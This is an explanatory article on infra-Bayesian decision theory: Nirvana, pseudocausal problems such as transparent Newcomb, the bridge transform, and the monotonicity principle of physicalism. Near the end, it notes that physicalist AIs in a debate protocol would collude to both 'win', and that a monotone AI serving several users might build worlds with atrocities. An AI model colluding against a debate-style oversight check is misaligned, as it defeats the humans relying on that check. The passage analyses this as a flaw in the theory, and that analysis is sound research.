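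A belief function is causal if it comes from a fixed set of environments that react only to actions, so that for each policy $\pi$, $\Theta(\pi)$ contains the results of playing $\pi$ against each of them. Counterfactual mugging is not causal without Nirvana, because an ordinary environment that pays \$10,000 after tails would also pay it to an agent that refuses on heads.

A pseudocausal belief function satisfies a weaker condition. Suppose $(m, b)$ belongs to $\Theta(\pi)$, and a second policy $\pi'$ could also have produced every history to which $m$ gives any mass. Then $(m, b)$ must belong to $\Theta(\pi')$ too. So what happens to the agent can't depend on what it would do in situations with probability zero. Acausal belief functions need not meet this condition.

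Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail are all pseudocausal. Gelb works through XOR blackmail in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*. An agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost \$1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the agent, sends a letter asking for \$1,000 if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the agent will pay. An agent that pays receives the letter 99% of the time and loses \$10,990 on average. An agent that refuses receives it only when there are termites, and loses \$10,000 on average. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses, whereas an agent following evidential decision theory pays because, once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that the house has no termites.

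Kosoy and Appel proved that adding Nirvana turns any pseudocausal belief function into a causal one, and that removing Nirvana recovers the original. An agent can therefore handle these problems using ordinary sets of environments without loss.

### Where a perfect predictor defeats the construction

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. Omega puts the million in the second box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing that box full, would take it alone. A policy must include a choice for when the second box is empty and one for when it is full, so there are four policies. Thomas Larsen works through them with smaller sums in *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (2022). The table below uses the usual amounts and assumes a perfect predictor. "Two/one" means taking two boxes if the second is empty and one if it is full.

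| Policy | Predicted one/one | Predicted one/two | Predicted two/one | Predicted two/two | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one/one | \$1,000,000 | \$0 | \$1,000,000 | Nirvana | \$0 |
| one/two | Nirvana | \$0 | Nirvana | Nirvana | \$0 |
| two/one | \$1,000,000 | Nirvana | \$1,000,000 | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |
| two/two | Nirvana | Nirvana | Nirvana | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |

The agent should choose two/one or one/one and collect the million. But Murphy can pair two/one with the prediction two/two. Omega then leaves the box empty, and the agent takes both boxes, as predicted. The prediction is wrong only about what the agent would do if it saw a full box. Since the agent never sees one, it never reaches Nirvana, and the policies two/one and two/two tie at \$1,000.

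Transparent Newcomb is not pseudocausal. An agent following two/two can find the box empty and take both boxes. Two/one would act identically in that history, so the pseudocausal condition requires the history to be possible for two/one as well. But an agent following two/one always finds the box full.

A perfect predictor is harmless if a false prediction would put the agent in a situation where it can prove Omega wrong. In another version from Gelb, Omega leaves the second box empty only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. An agent that would take only one box in that case would immediately refute a false prediction. It can safely plan to take one box if the second is empty and both if it is full, and it earns \$1,001,000.

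The original version also becomes pseudocausal if Omega sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose Omega makes the wrong choice about whether to fill the box 1% of the time. Under the prediction two/two, an agent that follows two/one now sees a full box 1% of the time, takes it alone and reaches Nirvana. A 1% chance of infinite reward has infinite expected value, so Murphy must predict correctly. The policy two/one then has an expected value of \$990,010, compared with \$11,000 for two/two.

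Kosoy and Appel offered two fixes for perfect predictors in 2020. The first is exploration, in which a coin occasionally makes the agent do the opposite of what it intends, and Omega, knowing this, then reverses its decision about the box. If Omega wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes, the agent will sometimes find the box full, and its intention to take only that box contradicts the prediction. The second fix addresses a discontinuity. A false prediction has infinite value to the agent at every error rate above zero, but the value drops to \$1,000 at zero. Kosoy and Appel added outcomes that are possible but have infinitesimal probability, and stipulated that even an infinitesimal chance of Nirvana has infinite value. Murphy then avoids false predictions even when Omega is perfect.

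One can also use an acausal belief function instead of the environments. Kosoy and Appel proved that, for any set of policy-dependent environments, the best policy under the resulting belief function is the one with the best worst case across the set. Policy changes in the distant future must have only a small effect on the present. In a repeated game, for example, Omega may fill the box based on the agent's next hundred choices, but not based on whether the agent will take one box forever. If the set of environments has one member, the result is updateless decision theory, which picks the policy the agent would have wanted to commit to before seeing anything.

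These results all assume an agent that already has the right hypothesis. Kosoy has since leaned towards the view that a learning agent shouldn't be expected to succeed in problems outside the pseudocausal class. In those problems, the agent must follow a plan after an observation that is impossible under its hypothesis, and a learner that makes such an observation should drop the hypothesis. This restriction is reasonable for a theory of learning, but it means the claim to solve all the paradoxes is too strong.

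### Infinite reward or a reward of 1

Diffractor and Vanessa considered giving Nirvana either infinite reward or the maximum reward of 1 in every later round. With infinite reward, any chance of refuting a false prediction is enough to deter Murphy from making it. The theory then covers the most problems, but an infinite value works badly with signed measures and with priors over several hypotheses. A reward of 1 per round gives cleaner mathematics and fits learning theory, but Murphy may now gain from a false prediction.

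Transparent Newcomb with a 1% error rate is an example. With every payoff divided by \$1,001,000, so that the largest is 1, the policy two/one is worth about 0.989 if Omega predicts correctly. If Omega falsely predicts two/two, two/one is worth only about $0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.011$, so Murphy chooses the false prediction. The policy two/two is also worth about 0.011, so the agent is again indifferent.

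There are two ways to fix this. The first is to make ordinary payoffs small relative to Nirvana. If a dollar is worth a hundred-millionth of a unit, the 1% chance of Nirvana is worth 0.01, while a correct prediction gives the agent 0.0099, so Murphy prefers to predict correctly. The second is to repeat the problem. Gelb has the agent play $n$ rounds of a noisy version, where one contradiction in any round reduces the loss for the whole history to zero. If Murphy predicts falsely every time, the expected average loss shrinks in proportion to $(1-\epsilon)^n$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate. The two policies tie in a single round, but over enough rounds two/one is best, and its loss approaches that of an agent whose policy Omega predicts correctly. Gelb also states a general theorem that, in pseudocausal problems, the lowest loss the agent can guarantee converges to the lowest loss possible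 in the original problem.

### Nirvana from conditioning

Appel rebuilt this part of the theory in April 2021, and described the 2020 post on belief functions as "somewhat embarrassing" for its many conditions and hacks. The new version starts by distinguishing two forms of hypothesis. A first-person hypothesis takes the agent's policy or action as an input, as a belief function does. A third-person hypothesis is a belief about the whole world, including the agent's behavior, and has no such input. The agent can use it only by conditioning on its own behavior.

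To get from a third-person belief $h$ to the value of a policy $\pi$, Appel updates on the event "my policy is $\pi$", gives every excluded outcome a utility of 1, and leaves out the rescaling:

$$h_\pi(f) = h(f \text{ where the policy is } \pi,\ 1 \text{ elsewhere}).$$

After an ordinary observation, the agent still uses its real utility for the excluded branches. Appel treats the agent's own choice differently, because an agent that has chosen one policy no longer cares what would have happened under another. A utility of 1 also means the agent judges a policy mainly by the distributions in which it is likely to follow that policy.

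In Newcomb's problem, with payoffs again divided by \$1,001,000, the third-person belief is a set containing two certain outcomes and their mixtures. In the first, Omega predicts one box and the agent takes one, for a payoff of 0.999. In the second, Omega predicts two boxes and the agent takes both, for 0.001. Conditioning on "I take one box" leaves the first unchanged and turns the second into a guaranteed payoff of 1, so the worst case is 0.999. Conditioning on "I take both" gives payoffs of 1 and 0.001, so the worst case is 0.001. The agent therefore takes one box. The 1s appear where the earlier table had Nirvana.

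The size of the reward also follows from the mathematics. Intersecting all possible beliefs gives a bottom element, $\bot$, which represents a contradiction. If payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, $\bot$ assigns every bet the value 1. If payoffs can be any bounded function, $\bot$ is the empty set, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention. These values, 1 and infinity, are the two values of Nirvana from 2020. Appel traced much of the earlier mess to combining infinite reward with payoffs between 0 and 1. In Gelb's version, which uses contributions and losses, an action that contradicts the prediction produces a contribution with no mass, so its loss is zero.

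The three classes of belief function differ in what the third-person belief is about. It is about the agent's policy together with the history for acausal belief functions, the history alone for pseudocausal ones, and which environment the agent is in for causal ones. In the pseudocausal case, the agent influences the world by acting so that bad histories become inconsistent.

### The cosmic ray and the agent's own choice

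Evidential decision theory is known to run into trouble when it conditions on an agent's own action. Suppose an agent can go left for a utility of 0.4 or right for 0.5. A rare cosmic ray can flip its choice and damage its later decisions, for a utility of 0. The agent is 99.9% sure that it will go left, so if it goes right, a cosmic ray almost certainly flipped its choice. Evidential decision theory therefore gives going right a value near 0, and the agent goes left, which confirms its original belief.

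Appel's rule gives different answers depending on how one encodes the problem:

| Distributions in the belief | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: 99.9% left and no ray, 0.1% right because of a ray | 0.4006 | 0.999 | Right |
| Two: certainly left and no ray; certainly right because of a ray | 0.4 | 0 | Left |
| Two: 99.9% left and no ray, 0.1% right because of a ray; 99.9% right and no ray, 0.1% left because of a ray | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | Right |

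In the first encoding, going right is worth $0.001 \times 0 + 0.999 \times 1 = 0.999$. Almost all of this is a reward for doing something unlikely. For the same reason, an agent that was nearly certain it would not launch nuclear weapons would have a strong incentive to launch them.

The second and third encodings avoid this because, for each action, they include a distribution in which that action is likely. In the second, going right causes the cosmic ray, so left is the correct choice. In the third, a ray is rare whichever way the agent intends to go. Going right is then worth $0.999 \times 0.5 + 0.001 \times 1 = 0.5005$, and the agent correctly goes right.

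Appel concludes that an agent should have Knightian uncertainty about its own action. An agent can consult its own prediction of what it will do and then do something else, so no single probability for the action is safe. The rule for turning a belief function into a third-person belief builds this in, by combining total uncertainty about the policy with the belief function:

$$D = \top_\Pi \ltimes \Theta,$$

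where $\Pi$ is the set of policies. Other hypotheses in the prior provide some further protection. If a hypothesis with a weight of 0.1 wrongly rules out an action, the reward for defying it is at most 0.1, and the remaining hypotheses can outweigh that. With infinite reward they can't.

### Is Nirvana still an ad hoc device?

A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* suggested that an agent using the Nirvana trick is just an evidential decision theorist who gives no credence to false predictions. Larsen agreed that the two coincide in Newcomb's problem but said they differ in counterfactual mugging. A broader version of the objection is that if Nirvana exists only so that Murphy will avoid it, one could delete the false predictions instead, and the theory seems to give only the answer its user built in.

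The 2021 derivation partly resolves this, because Nirvana now follows from a general way of conditioning on one's choices and no longer needs its own rule. Setting its value to 1 is still a decision about how to condition, though Appel gives reasons for it that are unrelated to predictors.

But the derivation assumes that the prediction matches the action, without explaining why it should. The Newcomb calculation worked because the set contained no false predictions. If the set also included the two mismatched cases, worth 0 for taking one box and 1 for taking both, the worst cases would be worth 0 and 0.001 respectively, so the agent would take both boxes. Whoever writes the hypothesis still has to specify Omega's accuracy, as evidential and updateless decision theorists do.

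Kosoy defends the theory by arguing that evidential and causal decision theory both assume an agent that already knows how its world works, and that the better test is a learner that meets such problems repeatedly. A classical reinforcement learner can learn to take one box in the original Newcomb problem, but it doesn't reach the best reward in Newcomb-like games generally. An infra-Bayesian learner with low regret must reach the best reward in any pseudocausal game that its prior includes. It could also learn which of the last two cosmic-ray encodings is correct, since they differ in what usually happens to an agent that goes right.

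## Which parts of infra-Bayesianism does the physicalism article use?

An agent that learns physics also has to work out what physics implies for its own sensors. To predict a camera pixel from a theory of quantum fields, it needs rules that locate the camera in the universe and translate field values into pixel values. It needs further rules to translate its outputs into movements of its body. Researchers call these bridge rules. In the usual framework, which Kosoy and Appel call Cartesian, every hypothesis predicts observations from actions, so it has to contain the bridge rules as well as the physics. On AXRP, Kosoy contrasted the simplicity of physical theories with the "monstrous" complexity of this translation. Because the true hypothesis has to include that translation, an agent that favours simple hypotheses has little reason to favour it.

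Kosoy's example is a towel thrown over the agent's camera. "All pixels are black" is a very short description of the agent's input. The hypothesis that physics is normal until all the pixels go black, when a constant of nature changes, is therefore hardly more complex than normal physics, and a Cartesian agent has to take it seriously. A physicist would dismiss it at once, because a covered camera is an extremely complicated event when described in terms of particles. A Cartesian agent also can't use the theory of evolution to explain its origins, because its hypotheses only cover its own actions and observations.

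Naturalized induction is the problem of designing an agent that reasons without a fixed boundary between itself and the world. In Kosoy and Appel's solution, a hypothesis describes the universe from the outside. The agent knows its own source code and works out where in that universe the code is running and on what inputs. The solution therefore requires a definition of what it means for a universe to run a program.

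### The bridge transform

Suppose there is a finite set of programs, each with finitely many possible outputs. A computational universe $y$ assigns an output to every program, and $\Gamma$ is the set of all such assignments. Most of them are wrong, but the agent can't rule them out without doing the computations. Let $\Phi$ be a finite set of physical states. Different hypotheses can use different sets. A physicalist hypothesis consists of $\Phi$ and a homogenous ultradistribution $\Theta$ on $\Gamma \times \Phi$, where $\Theta$ is a joint belief about program outputs and physics.

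Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is lit with probability 0.2 if the output is 0 and 0.9 if it is 1. The agent is totally uncertain about the output, so its hypothesis is $\Theta = \top_\Gamma \ltimes \phi$, where $\phi$ gives the lamp's probabilities for each output.

The bridge transform adds a third variable $\alpha$, the set of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. If every member of $\alpha$ gives a program the same output, the universe is running that program, and Kosoy and Appel call the program realized. In the lamp example, the program is realized if $\alpha$ is $\{0\}$ or $\{1\}$ and unrealized if $\alpha$ is $\{0,1\}$. The transform $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ consists of all contributions $\theta$ on $\Gamma \times 2^\Gamma \times \Phi$ that satisfy two conditions, where $2^\Gamma$ is the set of subsets of $\Gamma$:

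1. $\theta$ gives mass only to triples $(y, \alpha, x)$ with $y \in \alpha$. The physical facts never exclude the actual outputs.
2. For every function $s : \Gamma \to \Gamma$,
$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\big(\chi_{y \in \alpha}\,(s \times \mathrm{id})_*\theta\big) \in \Theta.$$
To apply this condition, replace each $y$ with $s(y)$, delete the mass wherever $s(y)$ is not in $\alpha$, and then ignore $\alpha$. The original hypothesis must allow the result.

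The second condition is based on the idea that if physics doesn't depend on a program's output, changing that output still leaves a believable world. Kosoy and Appel justify the definition mainly by the theorems that follow from it.

To apply the transform to the lamp, let $u(x)$ be the mass that $\theta$ gives to "unrealized" when the lamp is in state $x$. First let $s$ send both outputs to 0. None of the unrealized mass is deleted, since 0 belongs to $\{0,1\}$, so $u(x)$ can't exceed the probability of $x$ when the output is 0. Sending both outputs to 1 gives the corresponding limit for output 1. Together,

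$$u(\text{lit}) \le \min(0.2, 0.9) = 0.2, \qquad u(\text{dark}) \le \min(0.8, 0.1) = 0.1.$$

The program is therefore unrealized with probability at most 0.3. Kosoy and Appel proved that, for any single binary program about which the agent is totally uncertain, this maximum is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two physical distributions. That distance is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event, which is 0.7 here. The lamp behaves as if it showed the program's output 70% of the time and, the other 30% of the time, was lit with probability 2/3 regardless of the output.

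### Why a single probability distribution will not do

When a reader asked whether the same theory could be built from ordinary probability, Kosoy answered that on Bayesian hypotheses the bridge transform says, more or less, that all programs are always running. We can check this for one binary program. Replace total uncertainty with a single distribution $\mu$ over outputs and lamp states. Let $U$ be the total mass that $\theta$ gives to "unrealized", and let $R_0$ and $R_1$ be the masses it gives to "realized with output 0" and "realized with output 1". Sending both outputs to 0, and then both to 1, gives

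$$U + R_0 \le \mu(\text{output } 0), \qquad U + R_1 \le \mu(\text{output } 1).$$

The right-hand sides sum to 1, so $2U + R_0 + R_1 \le 1$. If $\theta$ is a full probability distribution, then $U + R_0 + R_1 = 1$, so $U = 0$. This holds even if the lamp ignores the program. Under total uncertainty, the argument no longer works, because Murphy can make either output certain and each right-hand side is therefore 1.

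Contributions with a total mass below 1 can still give some mass to "unrealized", so Kosoy's statement holds only "more or less". If losses are nonnegative, Murphy gains from this only if the loss when the program doesn't run is greater than the sum of the losses for its two outputs.

An agent needs Knightian uncertainty about a program's result to ask whether the universe is running that program. Kosoy's informal explanation is that the universe is always running 2 + 2. Nobody is uncertain about the answer, so there is no other answer to compare the actual world with.

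### How the agent evaluates a policy

Because $\Phi$ changes between hypotheses, Kosoy and Appel can't define losses on physical states. For example, an agent that cares about paperclips may find that the best physics describes only quantum fields. Kosoy and Appel instead define the loss $L$ on pairs $(y, \alpha)$, which record what programs output and which outputs the physical facts determine. A selfish agent's loss depends on its own code and the histories on which that code runs. The loss of an agent that wants diamonds depends on simulations of a physics in which "diamond" has a meaning.

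The agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis $\Theta_i$, drops the physical state, and mixes the results using its prior weights $\zeta_i$. To evaluate a policy $\pi$, it then keeps only the set $C^\pi$ of pairs that are consistent with following $\pi$:

$$L_{\text{pol}}(\pi) = \Big(\sum_i \zeta_i\, \mathrm{pr}\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_i) \cap \top_{C^\pi}\Big)(L).$$

Suppose the program in the lamp example is the agent's own code. Let the loss be 0.6 if the code runs and outputs 0, 0.2 if it runs and outputs 1, and 1 if it doesn't run. Murphy chooses the highest possible probability that the code doesn't run, which is 30%. Outputting 1 then has an expected loss of $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.44$ and outputting 0 has an expected loss of $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.72$, so the agent outputs 1.

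The intersection removes all mass on the action the agent is not considering, and this missing mass counts as zero loss, which has the same effect as Appel's conditioning rule of April 2021. Nirvana is therefore still part of the theory, although it does not appear in the formula. It makes no difference in the lamp example, because total uncertainty includes a full distribution for each action. If the hypothesis instead gave output 0 a probability of 0.999, output 1 would keep a mass, and therefore an expected loss, of at most 0.001. The agent would then choose output 1 only because the hypothesis makes it unlikely, as in the first version of the cosmic-ray problem. Kosoy gives this as the other reason Bayesian hypotheses fail here.

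Kosoy and Appel require the agent to follow $\pi$ on a history only if the universe ran the agent's code on all the earlier parts of that history and the history is consistent with what its computer would report. Without these conditions, the agent would be responsible for copies of itself with false memories, and an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn. They called this definition tentative because they had only one theorem supporting it.

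### Agents that do have a fixed boundary

A theory without a boundary should still give the usual answers for agents that have one. To test this, Kosoy and Appel take a causal law $W$, which is a causal belief function under its 2021 name. The only programs are the agent's own responses to each history, so $\Gamma$ is the set of policies, and the physical states are complete histories. The law becomes the physicalist hypothesis

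$$\Theta_W = \top_\Gamma \ltimes W,$$

which has the same form as Appel's third-person belief from April 2021.

Kosoy and Appel also need to turn an ordinary loss on complete histories into one on computations. If the universe runs a selfish agent's code on several incompatible histories, each history belongs to a different copy of the agent, and they count the loss of the best-off copy. If a copy's history breaks off early, they assume the worst continuation. Their Corollary 4.3 states that each policy then has the same loss as under the original law, as long as the law's predictions about the agent's computer are consistent with the policy. Under a causal law, the universe runs the agent only on the history that actually happens, so there is only one copy. A second theorem extends the result to agents whose computer runs other programs, provided those programs' outputs are not entangled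 with the agent's policy.

The result does not hold for pseudocausal laws. Transparent Newcomb with a 1% error rate is a counterexample. If an agent always takes both boxes, the second is usually empty because the agent would take both if it saw a full one. The bridge transform therefore counts that choice as realized in most cases. A selfish agent then treats the imagined visit with a full box as one of its own experiences, in which it leaves with \$1,001,000. Murphy can avoid this in only 1% of cases. Since the best-off copy determines the loss, always taking both boxes is worth $0.99 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 991{,}000$ dollars. The optimal policy under the 2020 theory yields slightly less, \$990,010, so the selfish physicalist takes both.

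A selfish agent can incur the losses of its simulated copies as well as its own. Kosoy and Appel regard this as an artifact that agents with unselfish goals should be able to avoid, but did not prove that they can.

### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can establish that the universe is running a program, but not that it isn't. If $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ allows a set $\alpha$, it also allows Murphy to replace $\alpha$ with any smaller set that still contains $y$. A smaller set means that physics determines more outputs. Kosoy and Appel wanted this property, called downward closure, because a closer look at the world might reveal computations that a coarser description missed. Learning more should only remove possibilities, so the coarser description has to allow for those computations in advance.

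The drawback is that it limits what the agent can value. Suppose a program simulates a person being tortured, and the agent's loss is 1 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. Murphy can always suppose that the program is already running somewhere, so the worst-case loss is 1 whatever the agent does, and the agent has no reason not to run it. More generally, a physicalist agent behaves as if its loss never increased when the universe ran more programs, which is called the monotonicity principle. It implies that no world can be worse than nothing. For a selfish agent, it also implies that death is the worst possible outcome and that extra copies of the agent can never do harm.

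Most people can imagine such a world, and Kosoy later called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. In the 2021 article, Kosoy and Appel suggested four responses. They thought the most plausible was that humans aren't perfect physicalists, since evolution never required them to be. Two others were that something is wrong with the formalism and that we should accept the principle. They also suggested that an agent can never be certain that death is final, so an apparent preference for death over suffering might be a belief about what comes afterwards. This explanation seems strained for people who expect nothing after death and still prefer it to torture.

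They also argued that a monotone AI might do little damage in practice. An AI that has to choose between the destruction of everything and something even worse is already in a disastrous situation, and it would usually have no incentive to create bad worlds alongside good ones. But they said that an AI that compromises between several users might build each of them a separate world, and Alice's world could contain atrocities against a copy of Bob.

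The principle also rules out some AI safety proposals, such as debate, in which two AIs argue against each other in a zero-sum game. A zero-sum game requires the two AIs' losses to be exact opposites, but two monotone losses can be opposites only if neither depends on which programs are running. Physicalist debaters would do better to cooperate and run both of their programs on the input "I won the debate".

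*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* traces the fault to infra-Bayesianism itself. Its argument assumes that the badness of torturing identical copies of a person grows much more slowly than the number of copies. An agent is offered the chance to give a child an ice cream by creating and torturing a new person. Because the agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, it supposes that the insides of quarks already contain vast numbers of copies of this torture, so one more adds almost no harm. It doesn't suppose that they also contain copies of the child enjoying the ice cream, because that would be good. With almost no added harm to weigh against the ice cream, the agent accepts the offer.

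Kosoy replied that this follows only if the hypothesis allows anything at all to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism makes that assumption because it makes the mathematics convenient when the agent refines its description of the world, but Kosoy did not know whether the assumption was necessary. The reply is correct, since a narrower hypothesis can exclude hidden torture, but someone still has to justify the exclusion for places the agent has never observed.

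Kosoy has since found a way to remove the principle, so that an agent can have a reason not to run a program. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains the method. The new "conservative" bridge transform starts with the old one and keeps only the contributions in which physics determines as little as possible. It then adds back whatever the second condition requires when the programs' outputs are changed. In the lamp example, every full probability distribution in the new transform gives a probability of exactly 0.3 that the program is unrealized, whereas the old transform allowed anything from 0 to 0.3.

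The conservative transform loses a useful property of the original, because learning a mathematical fact can now introduce a possibility that the agent's earlier belief excluded. For example, suppose the world has only one possible physical state and the agent is totally uncertain about the output of a binary program. The new transform then implies that the universe isn't running the program. If the agent becomes certain that the output is 1, the transform implies that the universe is running it. Kosoy also thinks that the old principle reflects a real limit on learning, which the new version doesn't remove: an agent can learn that a program is running, but can't confidently learn that it isn't.

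### Which pieces the article uses, changes and leaves out

The physicalism article draws on three rounds of earlier work. The original posts of August 2020 include *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, which gave the first full treatment of the causal classes and Nirvana. A December 2020 post added operations on infradistributions, and Appel's April 2021 post rebuilt the theory of belief functions.

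| Piece of infra-Bayesianism | Role in the physicalism article | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Convex sets judged by their worst case | Used | August 2020, after older work on imprecise probability |
| Measures with total mass below 1 | Used, without the separate number $b$ | August 2020; the special class where the mass and $b$ sum to 1 is from December 2020 |
| Semidirect products | Used to build joint beliefs | Mentioned in August 2020, developed in **December 2020** |
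| Intersection of beliefs | Used to evaluate policies | **December 2020** |
| Total uncertainty, $\top$, over the agent's policy | Used | **April 2021** |
| Causal laws | Used as the test case | August 2020, rebuilt in **April 2021** |
| Utility and a minimum | Changed to loss and a maximum | August 2020; the mirror-image sets are from **December 2020** |
| Belief functions | Changed to laws, which no longer serve as the basic form of hypothesis | August 2020 |
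| Signed measures | Left out | August 2020, already unnecessary by December 2020 |
| Update rule that uses the agent's utility on other branches | Left out | August 2020 |
| Nirvana as an explicit outcome | Left out; missing mass has the same effect | August 2020 |
| The original technical conditions on belief functions | Left out | August 2020, mostly replaced in April 2021 |
| Regret bounds | Left out; still missing for physicalist agents in 2025, according to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* | Mainly 2024 and later |
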